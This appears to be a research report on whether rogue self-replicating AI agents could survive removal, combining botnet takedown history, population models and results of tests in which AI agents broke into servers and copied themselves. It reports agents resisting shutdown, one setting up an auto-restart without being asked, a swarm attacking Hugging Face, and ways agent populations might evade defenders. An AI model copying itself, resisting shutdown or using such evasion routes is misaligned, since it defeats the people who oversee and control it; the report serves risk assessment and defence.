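# Botnet and Abuse Takedowns as Evidence on Whether Rogue AI Agents Could Persist

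## Botnets, takedowns and the question about rogue AI agents

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts and keeps itself running without any person's authorisation or control. If such agents copied themselves across the internet, companies and governments would try to remove them, and whether the agents could survive that is an open question in AI safety. No one is known to have had to fight such a population, so people who debate the question reason from the closest thing defenders have fought, which is malicious software, and botnets in particular. A botnet is a set of hacked devices that a remote operator controls without their owners' knowledge.

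A botnet, like a population of rogue AI agents, is unauthorised software running on many machines in many countries. Most owners don't know it is there, and no single authority can switch all the machines off. Security companies, internet providers and police forces have been breaking up botnets for about two decades, and they have often counted what remained afterwards. Writers on AI have made little use of those counts. Rohlf (2024) complained that fears of runaway AI replication are rarely based on analysis of similar autonomous systems and what held them back.

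Botnets are an imperfect comparison for rogue AI agents because the program on a hacked device is simple and cannot work out a way round a new defence. A person has to adapt it, whereas each copy of an AI agent would be able to adapt itself. The takedown record therefore partly reflects how stubborn and skilled particular criminals were, and some parts of it apply to AI better than others.

### How a botnet works

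Each device in a botnet is a bot. It may be an office computer, a home router, a security camera or a television box. Devices usually become infected when someone opens a malicious attachment or installs a doctored program, or when a scanning program that tries internet addresses one after another finds a device with a factory password or a known, unpatched software flaw. The attacker's code then downloads the bot program and starts it. On a personal computer, the program is usually set to restart whenever the machine does. On many cameras and routers, it is stored only in memory, so a restart removes it, but the next scan can find the same weakness and infect the device again.

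The bot then needs orders. In the classic design, it gets them by contacting a command server, a machine the operator uses to send orders. The bot commonly looks up that server by domain name rather than by a fixed numerical address, so the operator can move to a new machine and redirect the name without changing anything on the bots. In a peer-to-peer botnet, such as the long-lived Sality, the bots pass orders to one another, so there is no central server to find.

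Botnet operators make money by flooding websites with traffic for a fee, sending spam, stealing bank logins, selling access to ransomware gangs, or renting out the bots' home internet connections to customers who want to hide where they are. Operators benefit from size because the owners of the infected devices pay for the hardware and electricity. Kimwolf, a recent botnet made up mainly of Android TV boxes, infected more than two million devices, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

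### Where removal can act, and what it achieves

Somebody first has to notice the botnet. After that, defenders have a number of places to act, and different people control each one.

| Where removal acts | Who can act there | What the action does |
|---|---|---|
| Command servers | Police with a court order; the company that hosts the server | Stops new orders; the bots stay infected |
| Domain names | The registrar (a company that sells domain names and can suspend them); courts | Stops bots from finding the server; defenders can point the name at a sinkhole |
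| Infected devices | Owners, internet providers, device makers | Removes the code and, if someone also fixes the flaw, keeps it out |
| Hosting | The host's abuse desk, which is the team that handles reports of misuse; the networks that connect the host | Takes away the operator's rented machines |
| Accounts | Online platforms, cloud companies | Takes away the logins that the operation uses |
| Money | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Makes the operation harder to pay for and less worth running |
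| People | Police and prosecutors | Takes away whoever would rebuild it |

A sinkhole is a server that defenders run and redirect bots to. It cuts the bots off from their operator and lets the defenders count them, which is the source of many published figures on botnet size. There are well-known ways around two of the measures in the table. Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, knowingly ignore or evade abuse reports, and banned users can return under new accounts, which is called ban evasion.

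A takedown is a planned action that cuts an operator off from a botnet or removes a criminal service, even if the infected devices are not cleaned. News reports often say that police have "dismantled" a network, a word that can mean any of three different outcomes.

A takedown can cut the operator off from a botnet in a day, but about as many devices are still infected the next morning. The bots keep checking for commands, and if the operator regains a channel to them, or another criminal finds one, the botnet becomes usable again.

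Cleaning the infected devices depends on a very large number of owners, most of whom do not know they have a problem, so it is slow and rarely reaches everyone. A cleaned device that still has the old flaw can catch the same infection again.

Or the operation may have ended for good, meaning that the people behind it do not return with the old bots or with new ones. This becomes clear only in the months and years after a takedown.

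Any one of these can happen without the others. Police can arrest an operator whose code then stays on abandoned machines for years, and an operator who has lost every bot can start again with new infections. A successful raid proves less than it seems to because the first outcome can happen without the third. In 2021, for example, agencies from eight countries seized the Emotet botnet's servers and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

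### Two kinds of AI agent

How much of that table applies to a rogue AI agent depends on what the agent must copy to replicate itself. The main part of any such agent is a model, a large file of learned numbers called weights. The agent also includes a program that lets the model use a computer and some text files with the agent's instructions and notes.

A weight-carrying agent copies the model and runs it on hardware that it has obtained. Most safety testing focuses on this kind of agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, with model weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. Once it is running, a weight-carrying agent does not need any AI company's cooperation, but its weights are large and can be slow to transfer. A model with 500 billion parameters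 takes up about a terabyte, which would take about nine days to upload over a slow home connection of ten megabits per second. If developers have published the model's weights, a new copy can download them from a public site instead.

An API-dependent agent copies only its small program and instruction files, and each copy calls a model that some company hosts, through that company's programming interface (API). *Personality Self-Replicators*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, gives the fullest description, using OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, as its example. The files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another come to about 50 kilobytes. Copying takes a few steps, none of them hard for current models. The agent rents or finds a server, downloads the free framework, copies its own files across and starts the new instance. In the post's harmless example, a user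 tells her agent to do this on her own cloud account while she sleeps. The same procedure would be worrying if nobody were watching or if the agent were using somebody else's money. The post credits the idea to RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025 and that already contained an "API only" case.

Unlike the weight-carrying kind, every copy of an API-dependent agent has to keep contacting a model provider, much as a bot keeps contacting its command server. The provider is a legitimate business with good reason to help, so it can refuse the calls without a police raid. The post lists this among several routes to shutdown, along with the hosting company closing the server, payment firms cutting off the money, security flaws in the agent framework, and filtering by network companies. It also explains why each might fall short. For example, an agent can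 switch to another provider or an open model, and can disguise its calls so they don't look like one operation. The post estimates that shutdown could be anywhere from simple to very difficult, with the hardest case being an agent that uses an open model on a decentralised hosting network. Such an agent no longer depends on any one company and is much more like the weight-carrying kind.

Weight-carrying agents have no such provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that there is no "single off switch" once an agent has left the machines it started on. The paper also separates agents that replicate on their own initiative from AI worms that people release on purpose. The difference matters for removal because the person who released a worm can at least be arrested, but it may matter less with time. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026)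 describe a "launch-and-detach" system that earns the money it needs to keep running after its maker has lost interest. They expect a line of such agents to last whenever new copies appear faster than defenders remove old ones.

### The dispute

The comments under Segerie's May 2024 LessWrong post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, contain arguments for and against the claim that rogue AI agents could persist. Segerie argued that an agent able to pay for its own computing and adapt to evade detection would be practically impossible to eradicate. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would not be enough, because the model would already be in circulation and the agent could spread again if it survived in just one place. Segerie allowed that early, clumsy versions might be stoppable.

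One commenter thought the threat from rogue agents was overrated for models of roughly human ability. The agents would operate on the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to find them, with far less computing power than the AI companies. Growth would make their position worse, because doing more work would make them more visible, and spending serious money would mean having to fool law enforcement too. The commenter conceded that the crimes agents might commit to raise money are hard to stop, but thought it relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power.

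Another commenter answered that shutting down every rogue operation might be quite hard even with a concerted global effort, because many suitable chips are in private hands and nobody tracks them. Agents could rent them with minimal identity checks, recruit people to buy them in shops, or set up front companies. They could then divide into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with enough labour to arrange its own security, so that discovering one would not expose the rest. A third participant said they had rented three machines with eight top-end chips each the week before without any identity check.

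The two sides partly agree. The defender of the cells idea accepted that the world could limit the agents' scale, and explicitly did not claim that they would hold even five per cent of the world's AI chips or that survival alone would let them take over. The sceptic mostly argued that they would not matter much. Both positions allow for a small remnant that nobody can completely remove, and botnets have left many such remnants.

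They do disagree about whether defenders can in practice cut off the supply of computing power, and whether activity leads to exposure. The cells argument has a gap on exposure. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so whatever exposed one cell might expose many, unless each had developed its own methods. The commenter assumed that they would have the labour to do so. As evidence that such structures last, the commenter cited insurgent groups and hacker networks, describing them as very difficult to eliminate fully, but gave no cases or numbers.

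### Where agents stand now

In February 2026, the main international assessment, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), concluded that rogue AI agents could not yet persist. Models had continued to operate despite attempts to shut them down only in certain laboratory settings. They could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. In one laboratory study, a model had copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that the distance from there to robust persistence "remains large".

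That judgement relied on tests of models from 2025, and models have quickly become better at copying themselves since. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one expert said end-to-end success with Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months. Persistence has been studied much less. The experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested breaking in and replicating across a closed network, but deliberately did not test long-term survival on hacked machines. In two runs, the agent set up its copy to restart automatically if it was killed, without being asked to.

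AI agents have already attacked real targets outside the laboratory. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the 2026 attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as its running example. According to Sourbut, agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment, while full escape is hypothetical but perhaps near.

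The newest estimate comes from Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. The copies would spread slowly, with the population doubling over days, and there would be no central point to shut off. The researchers' tests fell well short of this. The one open model that completed the whole copying sequence was far too large for such devices. As Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the targets, which the researchers had left unlocked. Models small enough for the devices could not complete the sequence. The forecast of months assumes that small models will keep improving at their historical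 rate. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the evidence Anthropic cited on how such copies might be removed was the clean-up of a botnet.

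## When a population outlasts its removal

Qu and colleagues' condition for a lasting line of agents is that the spawning rate exceeds the takedown rate, where spawning counts only copies that come online and work. They neither derive this inequality nor put numbers in it, but it follows from the birth-and-death model, one of the simplest in population biology. The model also gives how fast a population grows or shrinks, and how much chance affects it while it is small.

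### Copying rate and lifetime

Suppose each running copy produces *b* working copies a day on average, and defenders shut down a share *d* of the running copies each day. A population of *N* copies then changes at a rate of (*b* − *d*)*N* a day, so it grows exponentially if *b* is higher than *d* and shrinks exponentially if *b* is lower. If the removal rate *d* is constant, a copy lasts 1/*d* days on average. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of working copies that one copy produces in its lifetime, which is *b*/*d*. The inequality in "Self-Sovereign Agent" is therefore the same as *R* > 1.

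An agent that makes one working copy every 10 days and runs for 14 days on average before someone removes it has a reproduction number of 1.4, and its population doubles about every 24 days. If defenders halve the mean lifetime to 7 days, the reproduction number falls to 0.7 and the population halves about every 16 days. A thousand copies would then take roughly 160 days to die out, according to a formula in the review *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010).

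Defenders could also reach 0.7 by halving the rate of copying, for instance by closing half the security holes that the agents use. The population would then halve only every 32 days, because each existing copy would live as long as before. So the reproduction number determines whether a population lasts, but shortening lifetimes eliminates it faster than slowing copying does.

### Periodic sweeps

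Takedowns usually come as single large actions, not steady pressure. If a sweep removes a share *f* of all copies every *T* days, and the population grows at a rate *r* per day in between, each cycle multiplies the population by (1 − *f*)e^(*rT*). The population survives only if this factor is above one, so *r* must be greater than −ln(1 − *f*)/*T*. *Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022) gives the same threshold for a harvested population with an upper limit on its size. Berenbaum's *Dose-response curves for agents that impair cell reproductive integrity* applies the same arithmetic to chemotherapy, where each dose kills a fixed share of the tumour cells and the survivors multiply until the next one.

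| Share of copies each sweep removes | With monthly sweeps, the population survives if it doubles faster than every | With weekly sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 days | 7 days |
| 90% | 9 days | 2.1 days |
| 99% | 4.5 days | 1.1 days |

Two 90% sweeps a month reduce the population as much as one 99% sweep, which is useful if the last few per cent of copies are very hard to reach. The agent with a reproduction number of 1.4 doubles too slowly to survive monthly sweeps that remove more than about 58% of copies. Anthropic's researchers imagine copies spreading across household devices with a doubling time measured in days, and that population might well outgrow a monthly 90% sweep.

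This assumes that every sweep removes the same share of the remaining copies. That is doubtful, because copies often survive the first sweep for reasons that also protect them from later ones, such as a hosting company that ignores complaints or an owner who never installs updates. If a tenth of the copies are out of reach of any sweep, the first sweep removes the other 90%, and later sweeps remove only new copies in places they can reach.

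Ecologists have also studied sweeps that remove a fixed number of individuals, so each sweep takes a larger share as the population shrinks. Hamman and McCoy (2018), in *Top-down pulses reduce prey population sizes and persistence*, simulated such sweeps and found that regularly spaced ones either always eradicated the population or never did, with a sharp boundary between the two outcomes. For the same total effort, large, rare sweeps worked better than small, frequent ones. They warn that this advantage shrinks if sweeps remove fewer individuals as the population declines. That seems more likely with AI agents, since defenders would find the easiest copies first.

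### Chance extinction

A small population can die out even when its reproduction number, *R*, is above one. A single copy either makes a new copy before someone removes it, with probability *R*/(*R* + 1), or is removed first, with probability 1/(*R* + 1). Let *q* be the probability that the whole line eventually dies out. Removal ends the line. A new copy leaves two lines, and both die out with probability *q*². So *q* = 1/(*R* + 1) + *q*² × *R*/(*R* + 1), and for *R* above one the solution is *q* = 1/*R*. *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models* traces the result to a 1955 paper by Whittle.

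At a reproduction number of 1.4, a population that starts from one copy therefore dies out about 71% of the time. One that starts from ten copies dies out only about 3% of the time, because all ten lines have to fail. Epidemiologists use the same formula for new outbreaks, including Ebola. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020) describe this use in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* and say the formula requires that the lines be independent and that there be plenty of hosts left to infect.

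If single copies escaped on four separate occasions and each line died out, that would be weak evidence that rogue agents cannot sustain themselves. With a reproduction number of 1.4, all four lines would die out about a quarter of the time, and the chance that at least one of five such escapes would take hold is 81%.

### Shared weaknesses

Independence is probably the assumption that fits AI agents worst, because copies run the same model and the same program. Suppose a removal method has a 99% chance of working on each of 1,000 copies. If the outcomes are independent, about ten copies survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about one in 23,000. If all the copies share the flaw that the method exploits, a single action can remove every one. In the extreme case where the method works on either every copy or none, the average number of survivors is still ten, but there is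 a 99% chance that none survives.

A shared flaw could be a stolen login that every copy uses, a single model provider, or a common source of money. Qu and colleagues compare ways a lineage might hold its funds. If all copies draw on one cryptocurrency wallet, its owner can stop them by withdrawing the money. If each copy has its own wallet, nobody can stop them all this way. Qu and colleagues expect wallets that benefit the developer to come first, because developers want the income. If so, early lineages would have a weakness that later ones might lack.

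Splitting up is the obvious defence, and the LessWrong commenter who imagined agents in separate cells was relying on it. *Mass extinctions* (2005) gives the idea some mathematical support. Its motivating case is the passenger pigeon, which apparently stayed in large flocks almost until it died out. In the paper's model, a population is certain to go extinct if its flocks can grow beyond a threshold size, and has some chance of surviving if they can't. The analogy holds for AI agents only if their cells are taken down separately, and cells made up of copies with the same habits may not be.

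Size protects a population much less when many members are lost at once. According to Ovaskainen and Meerson, if individuals die independently, the expected time to extinction rises exponentially with the number that the environment can support. If strong good and bad spells affect the whole population at once, the expected time may rise only as a power of that number. If the bad spells last long enough, size makes no difference to the expected time.

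### Limits on growth and new releases

Agents could not multiply exponentially forever, because they would run out of machines they can break into or hardware they can afford. In the simplest model with such a limit, the population levels off when copies occupy a share 1 − 1/*R* of the usable machines, which is 29% for a reproduction number *R* of 1.4. The limit does not end the population, but it keeps it smaller, which makes it easier for a run of bad luck or one effective sweep to eliminate it.

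Money limits the copying rate more directly. Qu and colleagues require an agent's expected revenue to cover its costs for model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, and an agent can pay for a copy only from what is left. Their evidence on earnings is thin. One agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, according to a LinkedIn post. Some systems report running costs of about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with these earnings and costs would clear $32 a week and need more than five weeks to save for a copy's first week. With a mean lifetime of 14 days, its reproduction number would be about 0.4. This calculation would not hold for an agent on hacked machines, because it pays nothing for them.

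Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that cloud companies and governments would stop such agents by arguing that central control affects "prevalence, not existence". The arithmetic partly supports this. Even if the reproduction number averages below one across the internet, a lineage can last if the number stays above one in a single refuge, such as the servers of a host that ignores complaints. But whether any refuge would be that safe for an AI agent depends on actual rates, which Qu and colleagues do not give.

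People can also keep a failing population going by releasing more copies. If each copy makes one new copy every 10 days and lasts 7 days on average, the population shrinks on its own. If someone also releases one fresh copy a day, it settles at about 23 copies for as long as the releases continue. Faster removal lowers that number but doesn't bring it to zero, so defenders have to stop the releases. Groups of agents could sustain one another in a similar way. Ovaskainen and Meerson note that a set of local populations can persist by recolonising empty places even though each would die out alone.

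A population can also last without being large. Thompson and colleagues give the example of the plague in the English village of Eyam in 1665–66, which killed perhaps 250 of 350 people, although models suggest no more than about 30 were ever ill at once. A population of rogue agents could likewise last for years and do a lot of damage in total while staying small, and neither side of the LessWrong dispute ruled this out.

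### A minimum population size

This report has so far assumed that each copy succeeds or fails on its own, so population size does not affect average growth. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, argue that this changes when agents work together. In their model, a population declines below a critical size and grows above it, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

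The model's units are active AI systems that can help add more. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system, and copying a weights file adds no unit until the new system runs. In each interval the population loses a share μ of its units. If units work alone, each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and a success adds κ units on average, so the population grows when κ*q* exceeds μ. This is the condition *R* > 1 again, and it involves no critical population size.

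If the units work together, they make one joint attempt per interval, with a probability of success *p*(*N*) that rises with the number of units. A success adds κ units for every existing unit, so the population grows when *p*(*N*) is above μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka derive the shape of *p*(*N*) by treating breaking in and setting up as a search through branching possibilities. They assume that each extra step of depth solves a constant share of the remaining failures, that the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with depth, and that useful work grows in proportion to the number of units. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the population cuts the probability of failure by a fixed proportion, which depends on a parameter they call the collaboration gain.

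In the paper's worked example, a laboratory tests 16 units and finds a 10% chance of success, but growth requires 20%. The population shrinks, so the laboratory might think the model is safe. With a collaboration gain of 0.035, however, a population above about 463 units would grow. If pooled work grows more slowly than the number of units, the threshold rises to 1,714. If units in large groups interfere with each other, the population may grow only when its size is between two limits, 761 and 2,610 in one version. If pooled work levels off and the collaboration gain is too small, no population of any size grows.

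These figures are illustrative, and small changes in the inputs change them greatly. The only public results that Crawley and Tanaka could fit on a cybersecurity task come from groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, and the task was to exploit known software flaws, not to establish new agents. Their fits give collaboration gains between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on the model's reasoning setting. In the worked example, the threshold of 463 becomes about 1,780 with the lower gain and about 88 with the higher one. The removal rate has an even larger effect. If defenders removed 50% more units in each interval, the threshold would rise from 463 to about 21,000.

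The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that a joint success adds units in proportion to the size of the population, as when one break-in gives every unit access. If a success added a fixed number instead, growth per unit would eventually fall as the population rose. The second is that the share of units lost does not depend on population size. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that larger populations might be easier to detect, as the LessWrong sceptic argued, and a removal rate that rose fast enough with size would cancel the benefit of numbers.

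If there is a critical size, defenders would not have to find every copy, because a remnant below the threshold would tend to die out on its own. Segerie's worry about survival in a single place would then be much weaker. The danger would come from a population that started out large. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack shared what they had found on a message board.

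### What botnets can and cannot measure

Researchers can estimate the removal terms in these formulas from botnet data. Sinkhole counts show how quickly the number of infected devices falls, which gives a half-life that can be converted into a mean lifetime. If clean-up alone halves a population every 30 days, the mean lifetime is about 43 days. To persist under the same clean-up, each copy of an agent would need to make, on average, just over one working copy in 43 days. The conversion is sound only if the botnet has stopped spreading, because new infections hide some of the removals and make the removal rate look lower than it is. Takedown records also give rough values for the share of a population that a sweep removes and the time before the next sweep, and seizures of command servers show how often one action can reach a whole population.

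A rogue AI agent might outlast a typical botnet if it moved its remaining copies when some disappeared, but it might not last as long if its need for powerful hardware made it easier to spot.

Botnets are of little use for the remaining questions. Bots do not pool discoveries, so they can't be used to estimate the gain from collaboration. How fast a botnet spread depended on its scanning code and on the people who kept improving it, so it is a poor guide to how fast an AI agent could copy itself. Estimates of that rate have to start from tests in which AI agents try to copy themselves.

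## How well AI agents have copied themselves in tests

The first tests split copying into steps. RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers four: obtaining resources such as servers, getting a model's weights out of the system that holds them, installing them on new machines, and staying there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper by the safety group Palisade Research. A model passed a task if at least one of ten tries succeeded, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent tries would still pass about half the time. RepliBench also scored the steps separately, and an agent that gets each of four steps right 80% of the time would complete all four only 41% of the time.

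The best success rate on AISI's simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, usually with ten tries at each task, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret, so outsiders can't tell how close 60% is to real copying. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In the later tests, too, researchers told the agent to copy itself or gave it a job that called for copying.

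*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared RepliBench with a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, in which an open model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts after the researchers gave it access to the target machine. The paper counted Pan's result as weak evidence that agents can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. It called the overall case speculative because neither study showed replication continuing without help past realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection. That conclusion is based on only two studies, and neither had an agent break into a machine and then copy itself there.

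### Copying a whole agent

Palisade's own tests, published in May 2026, combined those steps. The agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting program to it, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. The table gives the results for the first target server. The Qwen models are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
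|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
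| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Palisade's headline figures leave out refusals. That is reasonable for estimating what a model could do if someone removed its safety training, which is possible with open models. But refusals matter for a population of agents that nobody is helping, because a copy that refuses makes no further copies.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which a strong model installed a weaker one. The copies would lack Opus 4.6's skill, since they would run on Qwen, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs.

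The rise from 6% to 81% is also weak evidence of progress in breaking in, because the server was too easy a target to show any difference in hacking skill. Opus 4 took full control of it in all 36 runs but usually failed while transferring or starting the model. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a model working in 29.

The target machine had one planted weakness that was easy to exploit, and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests. It stored login details that real web applications rarely expose and had the right hardware, and the agent's instructions named it. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, compared such environments to "soft jelly". He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine would be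 very noticeable. The Palisade researchers point out that large model transfers are routine wherever people do machine learning. O'Reilly's objection is probably stronger for an ordinary office network than for organizations that own suitable servers.

Agents can fail to get a model running even on machines they don't have to break into. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports a side experiment in which an agent had full control of machines with suitable graphics chips (GPUs). The agent set up a local model and launched a copy that used it in 22 of 32 tries. When the copy could use a model running elsewhere, the launch worked in 30 of 32. Copying was less reliable when the agent had to bring the weights along, even with tools built for the job.

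GLM-5.2 was the open model that completed the copying sequence in Zhou and Freeman's tests at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Reuters reports that the models that struggled had under 30 billion parameters. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in a third of its runs, but it did so on a server with a powerful GPU, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

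### Copies of copies

A population grows only if the copies can also copy themselves. Palisade tested this by saving the state of a successful copy of the larger Qwen model and having it attack a new server with a different weakness. The second generation produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs. The third generation did so in 6 of 421 runs, or 6 of the 94 in which it didn't refuse. In another version, each copy had to launch the next attack itself, which worked in 2 of 32 runs with the larger Qwen model and 1 of 16 with a smaller one. With so few successes, the true rate for the larger model could be from about 2% to 20%.

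Palisade also ran one chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. From a single prompt, the 27-billion-parameter model made three copies in a row in 2 hours 41 minutes, each by breaking into the next machine, before the researchers stopped it. They had set up the vulnerable machines beforehand and given each one the address of the next. The run shows that such a chain can happen, but one run is too few to estimate how often it would.

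The worm experiments ran longer, for seven days each. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released one agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm used an unmodified open model from 2025 that fits on one GPU, inside an elaborate program that managed its memory and tools. On average, it took full control of 23 machines and launched copies on 20, or 62% of the network. The copies reached about five generations on average, and seven in two runs.

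Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. In most failures, the agent had found the right weakness but made mistakes in the attack itself. The worm spread anyway because other copies tried the same machine again and tended to use a different approach. For example, each of the 15 runs included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training, for a total of 45. Copies made 67 attempts on these machines and 41 succeeded (61%). If each success was on a different machine, the worm took over 91% of them.

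Retrying has limits. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, five attempts on each machine would infect about 94% of the network. The worm infected 70% in a week, and the researchers say the remaining machines were the difficult ones. An average success rate therefore understates how fast the worm infects easy machines and overstates its chances on hard ones.

The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and could reach all the others, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers also wrote installation tools because the model kept failing to set up its copies. With those tools, the worm installed a working copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. But the researchers gave it no tools for hiding, so a real attacker's version might cope better with defenders.

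### Copying while something removes the copies

Nobody tried to remove copies in any of those experiments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, comes closer to testing removal, with an agent that had to keep an online service available while an automated process repeatedly shut down the service's running instances. To succeed, the agent had to notice the losses and set up a separate service that the process did not touch.

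Of the 21 model variants, 14 never succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate at 70%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50%, and the other five scored between 10% and 40%. The published percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per variant, so small differences mean little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 40% when it had extra time to reason.

In most of the failures, the model did copy itself, but copying did not help when every copy was exposed to the same removal. Eighteen of the variants started new instances in at least some runs. Mistral Small 3.1 did so in every run but never escaped, because it kept adding instances to the service that the process was shutting down. Gemini 2.5 Flash also started instances in every run and created more surplus ones than any other model, but it escaped in only 20% of runs.

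These models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The agents already had permission to start new services, so they didn't have to break into anything or pay any bills. The removal process was also much easier to escape than a human defender would be, because it did not look for copies that had moved.

### From a success rate to a copying rate

The reproduction number depends on the copying rate *b*. A success rate per attempt doesn't give *b*, because it leaves out how often a copy gets to try.

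Suppose a copy takes *s* days to find a machine that it can reach, break into and run on, and each attempt to copy itself there takes *a* days and succeeds with probability *p*. If the copy has to find a new machine after each failure, for example because the owner notices, making a new copy takes (*s* + *a*)/*p* days on average. If it can keep trying the same machine, the average is *s* + *a*/*p* days. The worm experiments included both cases. Most machines could be attacked again, but some attempts left a service unusable for the next copy.

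Palisade reports that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. The table assumes one hour per attempt and compares two of Palisade's success rates. The ten-day search time is invented, because nobody has measured how long the search takes.

| Time to find a target | Success rate per attempt | Time per new copy if a failure loses the target | Time per new copy if it can try again |
|---|---|---|---|
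| None | 33% | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| None | 81% | 1.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 10 days | 33% | 30 days | 10.1 days |
| 10 days | 81% | 12 days | 10.1 days |

If a copy doesn't have to search for suitable servers, as in Palisade's tests, it makes eight or more new copies a day, and defenders would have to remove each copy within hours to stop the population growing. If the search takes ten days, they would have between 10 and 30 days. The success rate makes a large difference only if a copy can't retry a target after a failed attempt. The Palisade researchers expect finding suitable servers to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test that step.

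The copying rate may also change as the population grows. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, roughly three machines a day. Its spread was close to linear at first, not exponential, so the average copy copied itself less often as numbers rose. The experiment's design may explain this. There were only 33 machines, each copy reserved its target so that no two would attack it at once, and all copies shared a fixed pool of computing power for their model, however many machines they had taken. A worm on the internet would have far more targets but would have to find its own computing power. The researchers warn that the shared pool may have made the worm look faster than one starting from a single machine.

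Money and identity checks would be the main limits on agents that rent servers. No test of the whole copying sequence required an agent to pay for anything, so there is no measured copying rate for these agents.

To estimate *b* for agents that break in, researchers would need to run the worm experiment on a network where only a few machines are vulnerable and only some of those have a suitable GPU. They would count new working copies per copy per day, including the time spent searching, and record how often a failed attempt ruins the next one and whether later generations copy as well as the first. Without releasing an agent, they could survey how many servers on the internet have both a suitable GPU and an unpatched flaw, which would put a rough limit on how quickly copies could find new machines to run on.

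## What an AI agent needs to run, compared with a hacked device

Almost any device with an internet connection can be a bot, because the bot program only has to receive commands and send traffic. An AI agent that carries its own model weights needs a machine that can hold the model in memory and read a large part of it for every word the agent writes. Most devices in today's largest botnets can't run such a model.

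### Memory and power

A model produces text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Many recent open models use only a small share of their weights for each token. The machine still has to keep all the weights where it can read them quickly, because the weights the model uses change from one token to the next.

The strongest open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token, according to the company's *Kimi K3*. By the company's own figures, the model scores 67.5% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that the weights take up 1.56 terabytes and that the model, spread over 16 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, wrote 16.8 tokens a second for a single request.

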